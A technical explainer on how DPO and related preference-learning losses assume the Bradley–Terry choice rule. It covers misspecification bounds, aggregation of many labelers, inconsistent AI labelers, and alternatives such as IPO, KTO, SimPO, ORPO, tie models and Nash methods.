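Training on such data still produces scores. Suppose there are 100 comparisons of each pair, so A wins 140 times, B 100 times and C 60 times. The scores that minimize the loss are the ones that predict these totals. Up to an added constant, they are 0.58 for A, 0 for B and −0.58 for C. They give A a 64% chance against B, B a 64% chance against C, and A a 76% chance against C. All three percentages are wrong, but the average loss is 0.619, compared with 0.611 for a predictor that used the true percentages, so a developer watching the loss curve would have no reason to suspect a problem.

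This is an example of *misspecification*, in which no setting of a model's parameters can reproduce the process that generated the data. Here the cause is the assumption that each response has a score. A separate cause is a policy network too limited to represent the right scores. Fang and colleagues point out in their survey that $n$ items have $n(n-1)/2$ choice probabilities, while Bradley–Terry has only $n-1$ free parameters. InstructGPT's labelers ranked up to nine responses at once, and for nine responses, 8 parameters must account for 36 probabilities.

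Wills, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization*, turn the triangle test into a measure of how badly the rule fails. Let $\ell_{ij}$ be the log-odds that labelers choose response $i$ over response $j$ to the same prompt. The sum around a triangle is its *curl*, a term they take from a branch of mathematics that studies flows on networks. They draw three responses $i$, $j$ and $k$ at random, square the curl so that positive and negative values can't cancel, and take the average:

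$$\mathcal{I} = \mathbb{E}\Big[\big(\ell_{ij} + \ell_{jk} + \ell_{ki}\big)^2\Big].$$

This average is the *triangle-curl*. It equals zero exactly when the choices follow Bradley–Terry, apart from cases with probability zero.

Wills and colleagues then relate triangle-curl to the excess loss, which is the loss minus the lowest value any predictor could reach. They prove that the excess loss of the best available scores is at most the sum of two terms. The first depends on how closely the network can approximate the ideal scores, and it shrinks toward zero as the network grows. The second, $\mathcal{I}/24$, depends only on the labelers' choices and on which responses they compare, so a larger network does not reduce it.

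An upper bound alone wouldn't show that the error persists, so they also prove a lower bound. If both the true and the predicted probabilities stay between $\delta$ and $1-\delta$, the excess loss can't fall below $\delta^2\,\mathcal{I}/6$, however large the network is. They clip the scores to a fixed range to keep the predictions within these limits. The lower bound may be small. When $\delta$ is 0.1, it is 25 times smaller than the triangle-curl term in the upper bound, so the theorem shows that some error will remain but gives little information about its size.

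### What training finds when the rule is wrong

Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, work out which scores training is heading for when no scores are right. They show that, up to a positive scaling factor, the Bradley–Terry loss equals

$$\text{constant} + \sum_{\text{pairs}} w_{\text{pair}}\; \mathbb{D}_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\text{true choice probabilities}\,\|\,\text{predicted choice probabilities}\big],$$

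where $w_{\text{pair}}$ is the share of the dataset's comparisons that involve that pair. Training therefore looks for the member of the Bradley–Terry family with the smallest average KL divergence from what labelers actually do. Statisticians call this a projection onto the family. Pukdee and colleagues write about reward models, but the argument carries over to DPO's implicit reward when the policy is flexible enough.

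Because of the weights, the fit depends on which pairs the developers chose to show, even if the labelers behave identically. In the 70% example, equal numbers of comparisons gave 64%, 64% and 76%. If almost all the comparisons were between A and C, the fit would be about 60%, 60% and 70%. If A and C were almost never compared, it would be about 70%, 70% and 84%.

Pukdee and colleagues checked the projection on synthetic data. They took choice probabilities that followed Bradley–Terry and altered them to break the rule without changing the projection. The learned scores moved closer to the projection as data increased, and with about 131,000 comparisons they were close to it for both versions. But the predicted choice probabilities were still off by 6.6 percentage points on average for the version that broke the rule, compared with 2.8 points for the version that followed it, because the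 projection cannot match probabilities that break the rule.

They also describe a kind of dataset for which Bradley–Terry holds exactly, and it needs no labelers. Suppose that for each prompt, chosen responses come from one source with probabilities $p_+(y \mid x)$, and rejected responses come independently from another source with probabilities $p_-(y \mid x)$. If a pair contains $y$ and $y'$, the odds that $y$ is the chosen one are

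$$\frac{p_+(y \mid x)\,p_-(y' \mid x)}{p_+(y' \mid x)\,p_-(y \mid x)} = \frac{p_+(y \mid x)/p_-(y \mid x)}{p_+(y' \mid x)/p_-(y' \mid x)}.$$

Taking logarithms gives a difference of two scores, as Bradley–Terry requires, and the score of a response is

$$r(x,y) = \log \frac{p_+(y \mid x)}{p_-(y \mid x)}.$$

The preference data for Olmo 3 and SmolLM 3, which pair a large Qwen model's responses with a small one's, come close to this. If the developers sampled the chosen and rejected responses independently and didn't filter the pairs, the ideal score of a response is the natural log of how many times more likely the large model is to write it than the small one. A response that the large model is four times as likely to write scores 1.39. The large model may be more likely to write it because it contains better reasoning, or just because the large model uses more bullet points. Such a dataset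 would have a triangle-curl of zero even though it recorded nobody's preferences.

Conversely, whenever choice probabilities follow Bradley–Terry, some pair of independent sources would produce the same probabilities. An inspector therefore can't tell from a perfect fit whether the scores describe a person's values or the difference between two text generators. To find out, the inspector needs to know how the developers made the data.

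The independence assumption is easy to violate. Pukdee and colleagues warn about datasets in which developers produce the chosen response by editing the rejected one. The two responses are then near-duplicates, like the two versions of the poem, and Bradley–Terry may describe the data poorly.

### One score for many labelers

A group's preferences can be inconsistent even if every labeler's are consistent. In the classic example, Condorcet's paradox, one person ranks A above B above C, another ranks B above C above A, and a third ranks C above A above B. Two out of three then prefer A to B, two out of three prefer B to C, and two out of three prefer C to A. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) shows that no reward model can represent such a cycle, even under a definition of "reward model" much looser than Bradley–Terry. It also proves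 that cycles are the only obstacle under this looser definition. The 70% example has no cycle, so some reward puts its responses in the right order, even though no Bradley–Terry scores match the percentages.

*The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) analyzes a cycle with the same two-thirds majorities. Each of the three choices has log-odds of $\log 2$, so the sum around the cycle is about 2.08. If each pair is compared equally often, the best fit, by symmetry, gives all three responses the same score and predicts 50% for every pair. The loss on these pairs is then $\log 2$, the same as at the start of DPO training. If DPO reached this solution, the relative probabilities of A, B and C would be the same as in the reference model. Someone reading the implicit rewards would conclude that the labelers were indifferent, even though each had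 a firm ranking.

Dong and colleagues use the example to separate two sources of excess loss. A network that represents two responses identically has to give them the same score, and they call the resulting error embedding loss. The rest is agreement cost, which arises because no single set of scores fits the pooled choices. In the cycle, the excess loss is all embedding loss if the network represents A and C identically, and all agreement cost if it represents all three responses differently. The total is the same in both cases because the best fit is 50% for every pair.

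They prove lower bounds under which embedding loss falls and agreement cost rises as the representation gets finer, and they extend the result to DPO. In their tests on joke ratings, sushi rankings and human judgments of chatbot dialogues, embedding loss fell and agreement cost rose as the network used more dimensions to represent each item, and the total was often lowest at an intermediate number of dimensions. They conclude from this that a representation can be too rich. But if a finer representation keeps all the distinctions of a coarser one, it can reproduce the coarser one's scores, so the lowest achievable total can't rise. A rise in the measured total more likely comes from how the scores were fitted than from the cycles.

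Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell use the term *hidden context* for anything that affects the labels but is missing from the data, such as who the labeler was. Their main result, as Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) describe it in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, is that fitting Bradley–Terry to pooled labels ranks responses by their Borda count, which here means the share of its comparisons that each response wins. Borda count is a voting rule, so a developer who fits one score to many people's labels is in effect combining their preferences by vote, even if unintentionally.

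Bradley–Terry scores fitted to many people's choices depend mostly on how many people pick each response, and much less on how strongly they prefer it. Suppose 32% of labelers score response A 10 points above response B, because B is in a language they can't read. The other 68% can read both and score B 1 point higher for its style. Nearly everyone in the first group picks A, and noise leads 27% of the second group to pick A too, so A wins about 50% of the time overall. The fitted scores are therefore about equal, although the labelers' own scores favor A by 2.5 points on average. This happens because the logistic curve flattens out, so a 10-point gap produces hardly more wins than a 4-point gap.

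This example simplifies a construction that Gölz and colleagues use in a proof. It passes the triangle test because two responses can't form a triangle. Pooled scores can therefore mislead even when the rule fits perfectly. The example assumes that one person's points are worth the same as another's, which not everyone will accept.

Gölz and colleagues call the scorer this process produces a "mythical user". To measure how badly optimizing for this user can serve real users, they define *distortion* as the worst-case ratio of the best average utility any permitted policy could achieve to the average utility of the trained policy. Utilities run from 0 to 1, and a separate number, called sharpness here (their β, which is not DPO's beta), sets how closely each person's choices follow their utilities. If each person labels only one pair, no method can guarantee a distortion much below half the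 sharpness. At a sharpness of 10, some populations get only about a fifth of the average utility they could have had, even with unlimited data.

RLHF and DPO, which are equivalent in this setup, do worse. With no limit on how far the policy can move from the reference model, their worst-case distortion is at least roughly the sharpness itself. With a limit, it can grow exponentially. In the exponential case, most comparisons involve a response that the reference model almost never generates. Training fits those comparisons well but fits a rarely compared pair badly, and the limit then restricts the policy to the two responses in that pair. In the original DPO procedure, the reference model generates the responses that labelers compare, which rules out this kind of mismatch. Gölz and colleagues leave open how bad the distortion can get in that case.

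The natural model for recovering separate groups of labelers from the data is a mixture of Bradley–Terry models, with one set of scores per group. Fang and colleagues describe this model and note that such mixtures are hard to analyze. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) reports a result by Qin and colleagues that pairwise labels from mixed labelers aren't enough to identify the underlying distribution of preferences, which requires rankings of at least three responses. InstructGPT's labelers provided such rankings, but the reward model's loss broke them into pairs.

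### When the labeler is another model

In many DPO datasets a language model supplies the labels, so the imaginary scorer in the loss stands for that model. Whether Bradley–Terry suits the model depends partly on how it produces the labels. If it rates each response numerically and the developers mark the higher-rated one as chosen, the procedure gives each response a single score, at least within one set of ratings. If it instead picks directly between two responses, its choices can contradict each other.

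Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, tested seven open-weight models on such direct choices. The models had to pick the funnier of two jokes, which of two people a runaway car should hit, the US city with more inhabitants, and the isotope with the longer half-life. Each task had 50 items, and the researchers gave each model every pair repeatedly, in four wordings and both orders.

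They tested for *strong stochastic transitivity*, a weaker property than Bradley–Terry. If A beats B at least half the time and B beats C at least half the time, then A must beat C at least as often as the larger of those two percentages. Every Bradley–Terry model has this property, as do Thurstone's model and the 70% example, since 70% is no less than 70%.

The language models' choices violated it by more than sampling noise could explain. For example, OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly preferred to sacrifice the old woman rather than the athlete. When Chawla and colleagues kept the wording and order fixed, the violations remained statistically significant for every model on every task, including the two factual ones.

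Chawla and colleagues explain the violations by treating a model's choices as a mixture, with each answer coming from one of several internally consistent orderings. A single model then resembles a pool of disagreeing labelers. A mixture often predicted held-out choices better than a single ordering did. Fitting DeepSeek-R1 14B's choices on the moral dilemmas took nearly five orderings, while fitting human choices on the same dilemmas took about 2.6. But in eight of the 28 combinations of model and task, the fitted mixture collapsed to one ordering although the violations remained, so mixtures can't explain all of them. Chawla and colleagues also mention comparing items on several dimensions at once and correlated noise, as with the two poems, as possible causes.

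None of the four tasks involves judging chatbot answers, so the results don't show how inconsistent a DPO dataset is. They do fit with earlier work by Xu and colleagues, which Chawla and colleagues cite. In that work, language models used as judges also produced cycles, and the resulting rankings depended on which system was the baseline.

An AI labeler can also be too consistent for the rule. A language model run without randomness gives the same answer every time, even when it barely favors one response. The log-odds are then infinite, and no finite scores fit. Under Bradley–Terry, how reliably someone chooses a response indicates how strongly they prefer it. This makes some sense for people who waver, but very little for a program that always gives the same answer. Wills and colleagues exclude such labels from their theorems, and some of the losses that replace Bradley–Terry are designed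 to handle them.

It is harder to measure how far human preference data depart from the rule. The triangle test needs choice percentages for all three pairs among the same three responses, but a typical DPO dataset has a single label for each pair. Rankings don't reveal an individual's cycles either, because a cycle can't be written as a ranking. Wills and colleagues leave a practical estimate of triangle-curl to future work. Of these datasets, the chatbot dialogues that Dong and colleagues tested are the closest to DPO's training data, and the results suggest that imposing the rule does reduce agreement with pooled human judgments somewhat. The size of that reduction in the datasets developers train on is unknown.

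### Ranking correctly with the wrong rule

People who use Bradley–Terry generally don't claim that it is true. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) calls it a local approximation to a complex process in which labels also reflect fatigue, instructions and disagreement about values, and says it is useful because it gives a simple loss. Lambert's textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), describes it as an approximation that often works well. The rule also has a mathematical argument in its favor. Fang and colleagues note that it has the highest entropy of all the sets of choice probabilities that give each item the same average result, which means it adds as little as possible to what the win totals already contain.

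The main defense of the Bradley–Terry rule is that developers often care about which response is better and not about the exact percentages. In the 70% example, the fitted percentages are all wrong, but the fitted scores still rank A above B above C. The ranking is guaranteed to be correct when the choices satisfy strong stochastic transitivity and the data contain every pair equally often. If labelers prefer A to B, strong stochastic transitivity implies that A does at least as well as B against every other response. A therefore has more total wins, and the fitted scores rank responses in order of total wins.

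Without strong stochastic transitivity, the fit can get the order wrong even when there is no cycle. Suppose labelers choose A over B 55% of the time, A over C 60% of the time, and B over C 90% of the time. A beats both of the others, but B has more wins in total because it does so well against C. With equal numbers of comparisons, the best fit looks like this:

| Pair | Labelers' choices | Best Bradley–Terry fit |
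|---|---|---|
| A over B | 55% | 43% |
| A over C | 60% | 72% |
| B over C | 90% | 78% |

The fit puts B first. In a head-to-head comparison with A, most labelers would disagree.

Pukdee and colleagues state that a fitted gap has the right sign as long as its error is smaller than the true gap. Here the log-odds of choosing A over B is 0.20 and the fit is off by 0.49, so the sign flips. In the 70% example, the true log-odds is 0.85 and the largest error is about 0.30, so the sign stays right. A wrong rule is therefore most likely to misrank pairs that labelers found close, where a mistake also matters least.

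According to Pukdee and colleagues, large gaps between the true scores and high connectivity both help when training data are limited. Connectivity is their term for how well the comparisons in the training data cover those the model will be used on later. They trained simple reward models on 10,000 pairs from each of four public datasets and tested them all on UltraFeedback, a set of general instructions. The model trained on UltraFeedback was right 82% of the time. The one trained on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, which had similar gaps but much lower connectivity, was right 74% of the time. This supports their account of learning from limited data, but it isn't evidence that violating the Bradley–Terry assumptions is harmless, because the test labels came from another reward model and so followed a single score by design.

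For DPO itself, Wills and colleagues relate the loss to *contextual preference accuracy*, which measures how often the trained model gives the preferred response a higher probability relative to the other one than the reference model does. They adapt a standard inequality to show that this accuracy falls short of the best possible by at most $\sqrt{2 \times \text{excess loss}}$. In the 70% example, the excess loss is about 0.0084, so the accuracy can be at most 13 percentage points below the best possible 70%. The actual accuracy is 70%, because the two responses are ranked in the right order.

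Mohri and Zhong (2026) prove in *Mind the Gap* that for neural networks, a loss close to the minimum doesn't guarantee a correct ranking. This seems to contradict the previous result, but the two are compatible because they use different minimums. Suppose two responses differ by one comma, labelers always choose the same one, and every network in some class gives the two almost identical scores. A network that gives them exactly the same score then has a loss of about 0.69, nearly the lowest in its class, but it hasn't learned which response people prefer. Mohri and Zhong compare its loss with that of the best network in the class, so it looks nearly optimal. Wills and colleagues compare it with that of the best possible predictor, which is zero, so the loss is far from their minimum and their inequality doesn't guarantee a correct ranking. A developer who sees that the loss has stopped falling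 knows only that the network is near its own minimum, which isn't enough reason to rely on its ranking.

The size of each gap between scores also matters in DPO, because it determines how far the policy moves. In the 70% example, the fitted gap between A and C is 1.15, while the labelers' actual log-odds is 0.85. With beta at 0.1, training to the fitted scores would multiply the policy's odds of A over C by a factor about 21 times as large as the labelers' choices between those two responses imply. The factor for A over B would be about 15 times too small.

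## Direct methods that change the choice rule

The Bradley–Terry rule takes up about one line of code in DPO, and a developer can replace that line without changing the rest of the training program. Researchers have proposed dozens of replacements. All of them work with much the same training data, so researchers can test how much the choice rule matters.

To compare the losses, it helps to have a symbol for how far training has moved the chosen response relative to the rejected one:

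$$h = \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}.$$

The gap between the two implicit rewards is then $\beta h$, and DPO's loss on a pair is $-\log \sigma(\beta h)$.

### A finite target for the gap

Identity preference optimization (IPO) grew out of an objection to how DPO handles labels that are nearly unanimous. Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, start from an objective that covers both methods:

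$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi,\; y' \sim \mu}\big[\Psi\big(p^*(y \succ y' \mid x)\big)\big] - \beta\, \mathbb{D}_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big].$$

Here $p^*(y \succ y' \mid x)$ is the probability that a random person prefers $y$ to $y'$, and $\mu$ is the distribution the dataset's responses come from. $\Psi$ can be any non-decreasing function, and $\tau$ is the paper's symbol for beta. The score of $y$ is the probability that it is preferred to $y'$, passed through $\Psi$ and averaged over $y'$ drawn from $\mu$.

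If $\Psi$ is the log-odds and people's choices follow Bradley–Terry, this average is the response's reward minus a constant, so the objective has the same optimal policy as RLHF and DPO. But log-odds have no upper limit. Raising a response's chance of winning from 50% to 60% adds 0.41 to the log-odds, while raising it from 99% to 99.9% adds 2.3. At 100% the log-odds are infinite, so the optimal policy never produces the losing response, no matter how much weight beta gives the KL penalty.

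A small group of labelers will often agree on a pair of responses even though people in general rarely do. If 80% of people prefer one response, three labelers will all agree about half the time. DPO datasets usually have only one label per pair, which guarantees agreement. Azar and colleagues argue that RLHF suffers less from this because developers regularize the reward network, which keeps its score gaps finite. DPO has no reward network, so it lacks this protection. In practice, developers stop training long before any gap becomes infinite. *Explicit Preference Optimization* makes the same point about early stopping and similar constraints, and argues that any influence the reference model still has when each pair has only one label comes from them.

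IPO sets $\Psi(q) = q$, so the score of a response is simply its win rate against responses from $\mu$, which can't exceed 1. The optimal policy then satisfies

$$h = \frac{\text{win rate of } y_w - \text{win rate of } y_l}{\beta}.$$

Nobody knows these win rates, but single labels are enough to fit them. Each comparison enters the loss twice, once in each order. With the winner first, the target for $h$ is $1/\beta$, and with the loser first it is 0. Adding the two squared errors and dropping constants gives the IPO loss:

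$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{IPO}} = \Big(h - \frac{1}{2\beta}\Big)^2.$$

Multiplying through by beta shows that the target for the implicit reward gap is always 1/2. Increasing the gap beyond that raises the loss. Suppose two responses are compared only with each other. If 70% of labelers choose the first, the gap that minimizes the loss is 0.85 for DPO and 0.20 for IPO. At 99%, the gaps are 4.6 and 0.49. At 100%, DPO has no finite solution and IPO's gap is 0.50.

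IPO doesn't assume that any particular curve connects hidden scores to choices, but it still gives each response one score. That score is a Borda count, which also determines the ranking when developers fit Bradley–Terry to evenly sampled pairs. In the earlier example, A beats both B and C head to head, but B has the most wins in total. If all three are equally common in $\mu$, IPO ranks B first, as Bradley–Terry does.

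The IPO experiments used three or four possible responses and no language model. In one, each pair of three responses had one label, and the labels formed a consistent order. After 18,000 training steps, DPO gave nearly all the probability to the top response at every beta tested, while IPO stayed near the reference model when beta was large. In another, Azar and colleagues specified choice probabilities for four responses. They report that IPO picked the fourth response, which beats each of the others 75% of the time, and that DPO picked the first, which beats the second 99% of the time. The printed probabilities don't support the claim about DPO, at least if every pair is equally common, because the fourth response then has the most total wins and DPO's optimum should favor it too.

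### Labels on single responses

Kahneman–Tversky optimization (KTO), which Ethayarajh and colleagues proposed in 2024, doesn't need pairs. Each record contains a prompt, one response and a label of good or bad, such as a thumbs-up from a user. The loss on a record is

$$\lambda_w\big[1 - \sigma(\hat r_\theta(x,y) - z)\big] \;\text{ if good}, \qquad \lambda_l\big[1 - \sigma(z - \hat r_\theta(x,y))\big] \;\text{ if bad}.$$

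KTO uses the same implicit reward $\hat r_\theta$ as DPO, so it needs a reference model. The training program estimates $z$, the average implicit reward of the policy's own responses, as it runs. *SimPER* (2025) lists three KTO settings for the developer to choose: beta and the weights $\lambda_w$ and $\lambda_l$ on good and bad responses.

This model of the person comes from prospect theory, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's account of how people make decisions under risk. In this theory, people judge an outcome as a gain or a loss relative to a reference point. Each extra unit of gain or loss matters less than the one before, and losses usually weigh more than equal gains. The logistic function fits the first pattern because it flattens out in both directions from $z$, and a developer can set $\lambda_l$ above $\lambda_w$ to make losses count for more. Prospect theory was developed to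 explain choices between gambles, and whether people weigh a paragraph the same way when they press a thumbs-down button is a separate empirical question.

DPO gives the most weight to pairs whose labels most strongly contradict the policy's ranking, in effect treating the disagreement as the policy's mistake. Because of the flattening, KTO gives little weight to labels that strongly contradict the policy. A good response 3 points below $z$ gets a weight of about 0.05, compared with 0.25 for one exactly at $z$, before multiplying by $\lambda_w$. This reduces the effect of wrong labels, but it also makes KTO slower to correct the policy when the labels are right.

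KTO's loss also depends on the level of the implicit reward. Each record has only one response, so terms that depend only on the prompt don't cancel as they do in DPO, and the choice of the reference point $z$ affects training.

The log-ratio score can be trained without a choice rule. In *GIFT* (Wang, 2025), the policy writes several responses to a prompt, and each response receives an explicit reward. Training puts the explicit and implicit rewards on a common scale within the group and minimizes the squared difference between them. If the explicit reward comes from checking answers to maths problems, no part of the process models human choices, but if it comes from a reward model trained on comparisons, that model's loss uses the Bradley–Terry rule.

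### Doing without the reference model

SimPO and ORPO, both from 2024, keep the logistic function and change the score inside it. Both use the average log-probability of a response's tokens under the policy,

$$\bar\ell(y) = \frac{1}{|y|} \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x),$$

where $|y|$ is the number of tokens. SimPO's loss on a pair is

$$-\log \sigma\big(\beta\, \bar\ell(y_w) - \beta\, \bar\ell(y_l) - \gamma\big).$$

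Averaging over tokens keeps long responses from scoring badly just because of their length. A 10-token response with a log-probability of −10 is far more probable than a 100-token response with a log-probability of −80, but the longer one has the higher average, −0.8 against −1. The margin $\gamma$ is the score gap at which the predicted chance of the recorded choice reaches 50%, so training continues to widen the gap on pairs that DPO would already count as slightly right.

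Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2025), in *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur*, point out that SimPO behaves as if it had a reference model that gives every response the same probability. This makes its score easy to compute from the trained policy alone, but harder to interpret. Unlike DPO's implicit reward, SimPO's score also includes how probable the response already was before preference training, so a stock phrase may score highly because it is common on the internet, regardless of what the labelers thought of it.

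ORPO, short for odds ratio preference optimization, combines supervised fine-tuning and preference training in one stage. Let $p = e^{\bar\ell(y)}$, a kind of average probability per token, and let $o(y) = \log \frac{p}{1-p}$. The loss is

$$-\bar\ell(y_w) - \lambda \log \sigma\big(o(y_w) - o(y_l)\big).$$

The first term trains the model to write the chosen response, and the second is the Bradley–Terry loss with $o(y)$ as the score. If the average token probability is 0.8 for the chosen response and 0.5 for the rejected one, the scores are 1.39 and 0, and the predicted chance of the labeler's choice is 80%. Gorbatovski and colleagues note that nobody derived this score from a reinforcement learning objective, as Rafailov and colleagues did for DPO's. The score ranks responses, but no theorem establishes which reward the finished policy is optimal for.

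*Explicit Preference Optimization* also moves the log-ratio out of the loss, because of two objections to DPO, IPO and a wide class of related methods. First, the paper proves that any method in the class that improves the policy on prompts where the reference model is poor must make it worse on prompts where the reference model already produces responses in the same proportions as people choose them. For example, if the reference model gives two responses 70% and 30%, and labelers also split 70 to 30, DPO's optimal policy gives the first response 84% at a beta of 1 and 99.99% at a beta of 0.1. Second, as beta falls toward zero, DPO and IPO concentrate on a single response and lose the diversity in people's choices.

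Both objections hold only if a good policy should match the labelers' percentages. Someone who wants the assistant to give the more popular answer every time would be happy with 99.99%. RLHF has the same optimal policy as DPO in this example, so the disagreement is about the goal, and the paper acknowledges that the choice may depend on the application.

The first of its two proposed losses is

$$-\log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) + \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)} \;-\; \lambda\, \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\big[\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big].$$

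The left-hand term is Bradley–Terry in its original form, with each response's probability as its strength. The right-hand term penalizes the policy for making the reference model's responses improbable, and it grows without limit as the probability of any of them approaches zero. This prevents the unbounded gaps that IPO was designed to stop. The second loss is the squared difference between the policy's preference for the chosen response, $\pi_\theta(y_w)/(\pi_\theta(y_w)+\pi_\theta(y_l))$, and a weighted average of the label and the reference model's preference. In the 70–30 example, its optimum is 70% at every weighting.

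The paper's notion of an ideal policy relies on Bradley–Terry, and a response's log-probability is still a score for that response, despite the subtitle "No Need for an Implicit Reward Model". In a test with three responses, DPO and IPO put all the probability on one when the penalty was small, while the new loss recovered the intended 60%, 30% and 10%. With Pythia 2.8B trained on Anthropic's dialogue data and GPT-4 as judge, both new losses had higher win rates than DPO and IPO.

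### Allowing for ties

The Bradley–Terry model cannot record that two responses are about equally good. Developers usually discard such pairs, as Meta did for Llama 3. *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2024) instead puts two older models of ties into DPO's loss.

The Rao–Kupper model, from 1967, assumes that judges can't perceive small differences. A judge declares a winner only if the difference they perceive is larger than a threshold $\alpha$. If $d = \beta h$ is the implicit reward gap, then

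$$P(\text{win}) = \sigma(d - \alpha), \qquad P(\text{tie}) = (e^{2\alpha} - 1)\,\sigma(d - \alpha)\,\sigma(-d - \alpha).$$

The Davidson model, from 1970, keeps Luce's choice axiom and makes the probability of a tie proportional to the geometric mean of the probabilities of winning and losing:

$$P(\text{win}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-d} + 2\nu e^{-d/2}}, \qquad P(\text{tie}) = 2\nu e^{-d/2}\, P(\text{win}).$$

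In both cases the loss is minus the logarithm of the probability of what the judge did. Chen and colleagues set $\alpha$ to $\log 3$ and $\nu$ to 1, so that equally good responses tie half the time. The two models then make different predictions for a gap of 1:

| Outcome at a gap of 1 | Bradley–Terry | Rao–Kupper | Davidson |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better response wins | 73% | 48% | 39% |
| Tie | – | 42% | 47% |
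| Worse response wins | 27% | 11% | 14% |

Among comparisons with a winner, the better response still wins 73% of the time under Davidson's model and 81% under Rao–Kupper's. SimPO's loss has the same form as the Rao–Kupper probability of a win, with the margin $\gamma$ as the threshold. Read as a choice rule, SimPO with a margin of 0.5 implies that two responses with equal scores tie about 24% of the time, although SimPO never trains on ties.

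Training on a tie pulls the implicit reward gap toward zero, so the policy keeps the reference model's relative preference between those two responses. Chen and colleagues tested this on translation and on Reddit summaries. When they added tied pairs to ordinary DPO, which must treat one response as the winner, performance dropped and the policy stayed closer to the reference model. With the tie models, adding the same pairs did not lower performance. People did not label these ties, however. The tied translation pairs were those that an automatic quality metric scored most alike, and the tied summary pairs were those with the smallest reward gap under an earlier DPO model. The experiments are evidence that the losses can use near-equal pairs, but they do not show which model better describes human judges.

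### Preferences without scores

All the methods so far give each response a score, so none of them can represent a cycle of preferences. A network that takes both responses as input can instead model the pairwise probabilities $p(y \succ y' \mid x)$ directly. It can learn a cycle, but then no response in the cycle is the best, and producing the highest-scoring response no longer makes sense as a goal.

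Nash methods replace that goal with a game. Two policies each write a response to the same prompt, and each tries to have its response preferred:

$$\max_{\pi}\, \min_{\pi'}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi,\; y' \sim \pi'}\big[p(y \succ y' \mid x)\big].$$

The solution is a Nash equilibrium, a policy that no opponent can beat more than half the time. In the example where Bradley–Terry and IPO favor B, the equilibrium policy always produces A, because A beats both other responses. If three responses form a cycle in which each beats the next with probability 2/3, the equilibrium policy produces each one a third of the time.

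Liu and colleagues' survey describes several methods of this kind. Nash-MD learns a preference model from people's comparisons, then trains the policy to compete against itself, or a slight variant of itself, under that model. SPPO trains the policy to compete against its previous version, and DNO compares the policy's outputs with one another and with a teacher model's. IPO-MD samples fresh responses from a mixture of the policy and the reference model, uses a preference model to compare them, and applies IPO's loss.

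Nash-MD and IPO-MD therefore bring back a separate network to stand in for the labelers, so they aren't direct methods in the strict sense. An inspector can ask that network about any pair of responses, though not for the score of one. The policy's log-ratio also has a different meaning. If the game includes a KL penalty with coefficient beta, then at equilibrium

$$\beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} = \text{win rate of } y \text{ against } \pi \text{ itself} + \text{a constant for the prompt}.$$

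IPO scores a response by its win rate against a fixed set of opponents. Here the opponent is instead the policy, so a response's score can change when the policy changes, even if people's preferences stay the same.

The table puts the methods side by side, with subscripts $w$ and $l$ for the chosen and rejected responses.

| Method | Loss on one example | Assumption about people | Reference model? | Score available afterwards |
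|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | $-\log\sigma(\beta h)$ | Choices follow Bradley–Terry | Yes | Implicit reward, in log-odds |
| IPO | $\big(h - \frac{1}{2\beta}\big)^2$ | No curve; what counts is a response's win rate | Yes | Implicit reward, in units of win rate |
| KTO | $\lambda_w[1-\sigma(\hat r - z)]$ or $\lambda_l[1-\sigma(z-\hat r)]$ | They judge a response as a gain or loss from a reference point | Yes | Implicit reward, relative to $z$ |
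| SimPO | $-\log\sigma(\beta\bar\ell_w - \beta\bar\ell_l - \gamma)$ | Bradley–Terry with a margin | No | Average log-probability per token |
| ORPO | $-\bar\ell_w - \lambda\log\sigma(o_w - o_l)$ | Bradley–Terry | No | Log-odds of the average token probability |
| *Explicit Preference Optimization*, first loss | $-\log\frac{\pi_w}{\pi_w + \pi_l}$ plus a penalty | Bradley–Terry | Only its responses | Log-probability |
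| DPO with Rao–Kupper ties | $-\log P(\text{win})$ or $-\log P(\text{tie})$ | They can't perceive small differences | Yes | Implicit reward |
| DPO with Davidson ties | $-\log P(\text{win})$ or $-\log P(\text{tie})$ | Luce's axiom, with more ties between close responses | Yes | Implicit reward |
| Nash methods | A game between policies | Any pairwise preferences, including cycles | Usually | None that is independent of the policy |

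### Same data, different rule

If it matters how well the choice rule in the loss models people, changing the rule while keeping the data fixed should change the result. Papers that introduce a new method usually report an improvement over DPO, but they use different models and data, and may tune their own method more carefully. The best evidence comes from comparisons that use the same starting model, preference pairs and amount of tuning for every method.

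Gorbatovski and colleagues ran such a comparison with eight losses, trying at least six values of beta and four learning rates for each. On Reddit summaries, with a 3-billion-parameter Llama model and GPT-4o as judge, the tuned methods were hard to tell apart:

| Method | Win rate against reference summaries |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuned model before preference training | 35.6% |
| DPO | 91.2% |
| IPO | 91.4% |
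| SimPO | 91.6% |
| ORPO | 90.2% |
| Four other losses | 87.2% to 92.6% |

Preference training of any kind added more than 50 points, and replacing DPO's rule with IPO's added 0.2.

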